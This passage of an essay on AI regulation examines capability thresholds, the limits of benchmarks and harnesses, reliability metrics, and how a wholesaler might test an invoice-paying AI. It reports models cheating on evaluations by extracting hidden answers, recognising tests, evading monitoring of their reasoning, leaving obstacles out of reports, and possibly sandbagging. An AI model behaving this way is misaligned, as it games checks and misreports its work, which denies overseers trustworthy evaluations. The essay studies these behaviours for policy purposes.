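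He preferred to base tiers on demonstrated impact, as the EU does for online platforms, which face stricter rules once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Few people use a foundation model directly, so he suggested counting the products built on it or the users of those products. Companies registering a high-risk system in the EU's public database would have to name the underlying model. He acknowledged that a model must be on the market for some time before anyone can measure its impact. By then a dangerous model may already have done harm.

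A register like this would address a problem that capability tiers miss. In the earlier example, builders were exposed to far more harm when 100 wholesalers used one system than when they used unrelated systems. No wholesaler could detect the difference, but a regulator with a list of who used which model could. Bommasani's version would not have been enough, though, because it covers only high-risk uses, and paying invoices isn't one.

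Regulators have better access to information than they did in 2023. The EU requires developers to report models above its threshold, and Amodei's evaluators would see much that developers don't publish. But the numbers are still hard to trust. OpenAI wants to base thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. FLI would require the company to prove that its model is safe, so a regulator who lacks information could refuse approval. This would protect the public from an unknown model, but it would also keep a safe model off the market if the company couldn't prove its safety.

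### Who gains from the limits?

Amodei and Altman run companies that could afford to comply with the rules they propose. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that such rules let established firms write the requirements and then shut out competitors who can't pay for as many lawyers. His criticism appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan account. He also asks who would restrain the officials with the power to stop a model. Caputo and colleagues, who support tiers, also warn that companies could capture the regulators and auditors meant to supervise them.

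Supporters can point out that the strictest requirements would apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect a start-up that builds products on somebody else's model. OpenAI adds that common standards protect careful developers from losing business to less careful ones, and cites the cost of its own decision to pause training in September. A company that built a frontier model to compete with OpenAI would still face the strictest requirements.

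The lower tiers could harm small firms more than large ones. FLI requires an audit of every RT1 system in each country where people can use it. Suppose an audit costs $50,000, and a software firm sells its expert-level invoice program in 20 countries. The audits would cost $1 million, which is half the revenue of a firm with $2 million in sales but 0.05% for a firm with $2 billion. Aguirre's version would avoid most of this cost, because it requires safety cases from RT1 systems only where their risk and use justify it. Countries could also agree to accept one another's audits. Without one of those changes, the narrow, predictable program the wholesaler wanted might no longer be for sale, and only a large vendor might be able to afford to offer an alternative.

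## Can capability be measured well enough to set a limit?

An auditor deciding whether the wholesaler's invoice program was "expert-level" would need a test and a pass mark. The test should give roughly the same score whoever runs it, or the permit would depend on the choice of tester. The score should also be hard to manipulate and related to the job.

A permit that requires a minimum score gives developers a reason to train their models for the test, while one that sets a maximum gives them a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. People designed most existing tests to find out how good a model is, so the tests guard mainly against inflated scores.

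### Training compute and combined indexes

The amount of computing used to train a model is the most stable measure for setting a limit. The developer can estimate it in advance, and the model can't change it by behaving differently in a test. But it is only loosely related to what the model can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the speedup, and attributed roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

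The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. But if the estimate is right, models trained just below a computing threshold are gaining ability much faster than lawmakers could have expected from the earlier trend.

An index of test scores measures results instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. Training a model to do well on one test would barely change its index score, but the scores are still imprecise. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. A limit of 146 would permit Gemini 2.5 Pro and prohibit o3, although the true score of either model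 could be on the other side of the limit.

A change to the index can also change a model's score, even if the model stays the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its index. By November the same model had 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the index changed. Under a legal limit of 55, a model that the wholesaler bought lawfully in September would have been over the limit by November.

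The bigger problem is that a model's score may not show how well it can do the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The same model in different software

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to pass it information and carry out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much the harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

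| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% at its best setting, depending on the harness, and the higher score cost less to produce ($18,817 instead of $26,098). ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both measurements are reasonable, but a law that capped scores at 80% would have to specify which harness to use.

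Even specialists confuse a model's capability with the effect of its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. TNW itself had published the comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

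To check a model against a maximum, the regulator should use the best harness it can find, since customers can use it too. But someone may build a better one after the model has passed. To check a model against a minimum, the wholesaler needs the score in its own harness, connected to its own accounts software, and no published table will contain that score.

### The length of task a model can finish

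METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, defined it as how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In principle, a regulator could require extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above, say, 24 hours.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

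| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest figure is more than ten times as long. The usual method, which gives no credit for cheating, would let GPT-5.6 Sol pass under a 24-hour limit. That method makes sense for a ranking, but under a maximum it would help a model pass because it had cheated. The wholesaler would want to know that a model can find and extract hidden answers before connecting it to a bank account.

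The measure also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. Many of those tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers train for anyway.

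Results on real work are lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, and so greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can complete.

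METR accepts part of this criticism. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matching an invoice to a purchase order is a tidy task, so the time horizon may be a fair guide to that part of the wholesaler's work. It may be a worse guide to deciding whether to trust a supplier's explanation, which is much less tidy.

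### Why half right is not enough

A payments system that succeeded half the time would get 5,000 of the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly invoices wrong. In the earlier cost comparison, the general system made 40 errors, a success rate of 99.6%. Suppose that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If *H* is its 50% horizon, the longest task it completes with probability *p* is

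H × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

The table uses 11.3 hours for *H*.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.6 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.6% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

A clerk might spend about four minutes on an awkward invoice. The calculation is only an illustration, because failures may not be spread evenly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

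Even an accurate success rate leaves out how a system fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four aspects of reliability with 12 metrics. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing each time. Robustness is whether it copes with faults and rewording. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

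They ran each task five times and calculated the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. Suppose one system is always right on nine kinds of invoice and always wrong on the tenth. Another is right 90% of the time on every kind. Both are 90% accurate, but the first, whose failures a clerk can plan for, has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.64.

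Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general office and research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task. Merely rewording the instructions also made many models do worse.

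Other aspects improved with capability. Recent models judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. But incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation in customer service for every model, which is discouraging for a company that wants to automate payments.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability guarantees reliability only when accuracy is perfect. The newest models in their study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If it got each remaining question right four times out of five, its average accuracy would be 92.5%, but it would still have answered 37.5% of the questions wrong at least once.

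A company would need to adapt the metrics before using them for payments. The safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity, but counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. A $500,000 fraud is far more than four times as bad as a rounding error. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and uses a language model to judge violations. It recommends setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, and this recommendation does not depend on these choices.

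### Models that recognise a test

A score is also hard to interpret if the model knows that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. At the wholesaler, such a model might fail to report that a delivery note is missing.

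Tests that understate a model's capability are a particular problem for limits set as maximum scores, because a highly capable model can score below the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index but came twelfth in Andon Labs' vending simulation, where it identified the simulation as a test. A regulator that relied on the simulation would have classed it as mediocre. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

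Better conduct in tests isn't always reassuring. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for people to notice. It writes that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### How soon a fixed limit dates

The best model on Epoch's index scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 1.3 points a month. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best by about four months. The table covers a hypothetical limit set by a regulator in August 2025, assuming that both the pace and the gap stay the same.

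| Limit | Best model passes it after | Open-weight models pass it after |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 160 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 170 | 15 months | 19 months |
| 180 | 23 months | 27 months |

Epoch itself estimates a slightly slower trend since September 2024, of 14 points a year. Even at that pace, the best score would rise by more than 40 points in three years, which is less time than the EU will have taken between adopting the AI Act and putting its high-risk duties into effect.

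Tests can become outdated even faster than limits. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Once every leading model passes a test, it can no longer be used to tell which of them is stronger.

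A limit can be reasonable even if more models exceed it each year. If the danger is that a model could break through the wholesaler's payment software, the limit should depend on how well the software resists attack, and shouldn't rise merely because models have improved. But a regulator would have to expect most new models to exceed such a limit within a year or two, and decide in advance whether it was prepared to enforce it.

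### Limits that move, and approval for one role

A regulator could instead set the limit relative to the best model, for example by allowing companies to use only models that score at least ten points lower. In September 2026 that would have permitted models scoring up to 157, about eight months behind the best. The delay would give other users time to find a model's faults before the wholesaler trusted the model with its money.

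But the permitted level would rise even if nobody had made the stronger models safer. The reference point would also keep changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that no model since has led for as long. With open-weight models four months behind the leading ones, an eight-month delay would also leave honest companies using weaker models than a fraudster could download.

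Approving one version of a model for one role doesn't require a general capability score. Like the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose, the approval would cover only one combination of model, instructions, tools and harness. The release of a stronger rival model would not affect it.

Frequent updates make this approach expensive. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about 11 weeks. If each retest cost $10,000, retesting after every update at that pace would cost about $47,000 a year, almost two-thirds of the $72,000 that the general system saved in the earlier example. The wholesaler could skip most updates, provided the old version remained available and had no serious security faults.

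A vendor may also make changes that are harder to notice, such as altering the instructions or the harness while keeping the product's name, or sending certain requests to a different model. IBTimes UK reports that the organisers of one professional-work test excluded nine of Claude Fable 5.2's 122 tasks because a fallback model had been used. The wholesaler's contract should therefore name the exact version and any fallback, and require notice before either changes.

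### A test for paying invoices

The wholesaler could begin with 3,000 past invoices, which no developer is likely to have trained on. Someone must check the recorded outcomes first, because the clerk will have made mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 0.4%, the company could accept no more than six errors in 3,000 invoices. Running each invoice five times, sometimes with reworded instructions, would measure consistency, but the repeats wouldn't count as extra invoices.

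Rare exceptions need a separate pass mark. If 100 of the 3,000 invoices were exceptions, a system could get all of them wrong and still score 96.7% overall. Past records may contain only one or two supplier mergers, so the clerk would have to write more examples of these, as well as examples of partial deliveries, credit notes and duplicates under new invoice numbers.

The company should also pay someone to attempt fraud, using dummy bank accounts. That person could forge a merger letter, hide instructions in an invoice or phone the office to say a payment was urgent. If 59 attempts all failed, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar attempts would succeed. Real fraudsters will look for methods the tester didn't try, so the company must keep the payment cap even if every test attempt fails. It must also count the genuine requests the system refuses, as it does when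 testing the clerk.

The next step is a trial in shadow mode, alongside the staff. The system is less likely to detect that it is being tested when the invoices are new than when they come from a file of old ones. If it refers 8% of invoices to the clerk in the earlier test but only 2% in the trial, the company should find out why before going further.

After each announced update, the company would repeat the tests with some new cases. To detect unannounced updates, it could run the same 200 invoices every week and count how many answers had changed. If two answers usually change but 15 change one week, somebody has probably altered the system, even if most of the new answers are right.

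The wholesaler would learn little from this test about what the model could do outside its role, such as breaking into the payment software. The wholesaler depends on the developer or a government institute to test for that. Pricing is harder to test than payments, because old sales records don't show what customers would have bought at another price. The wholesaler could check that the system stays within its price limits and refuses a rival's offer to fix prices, then try it at one depot.
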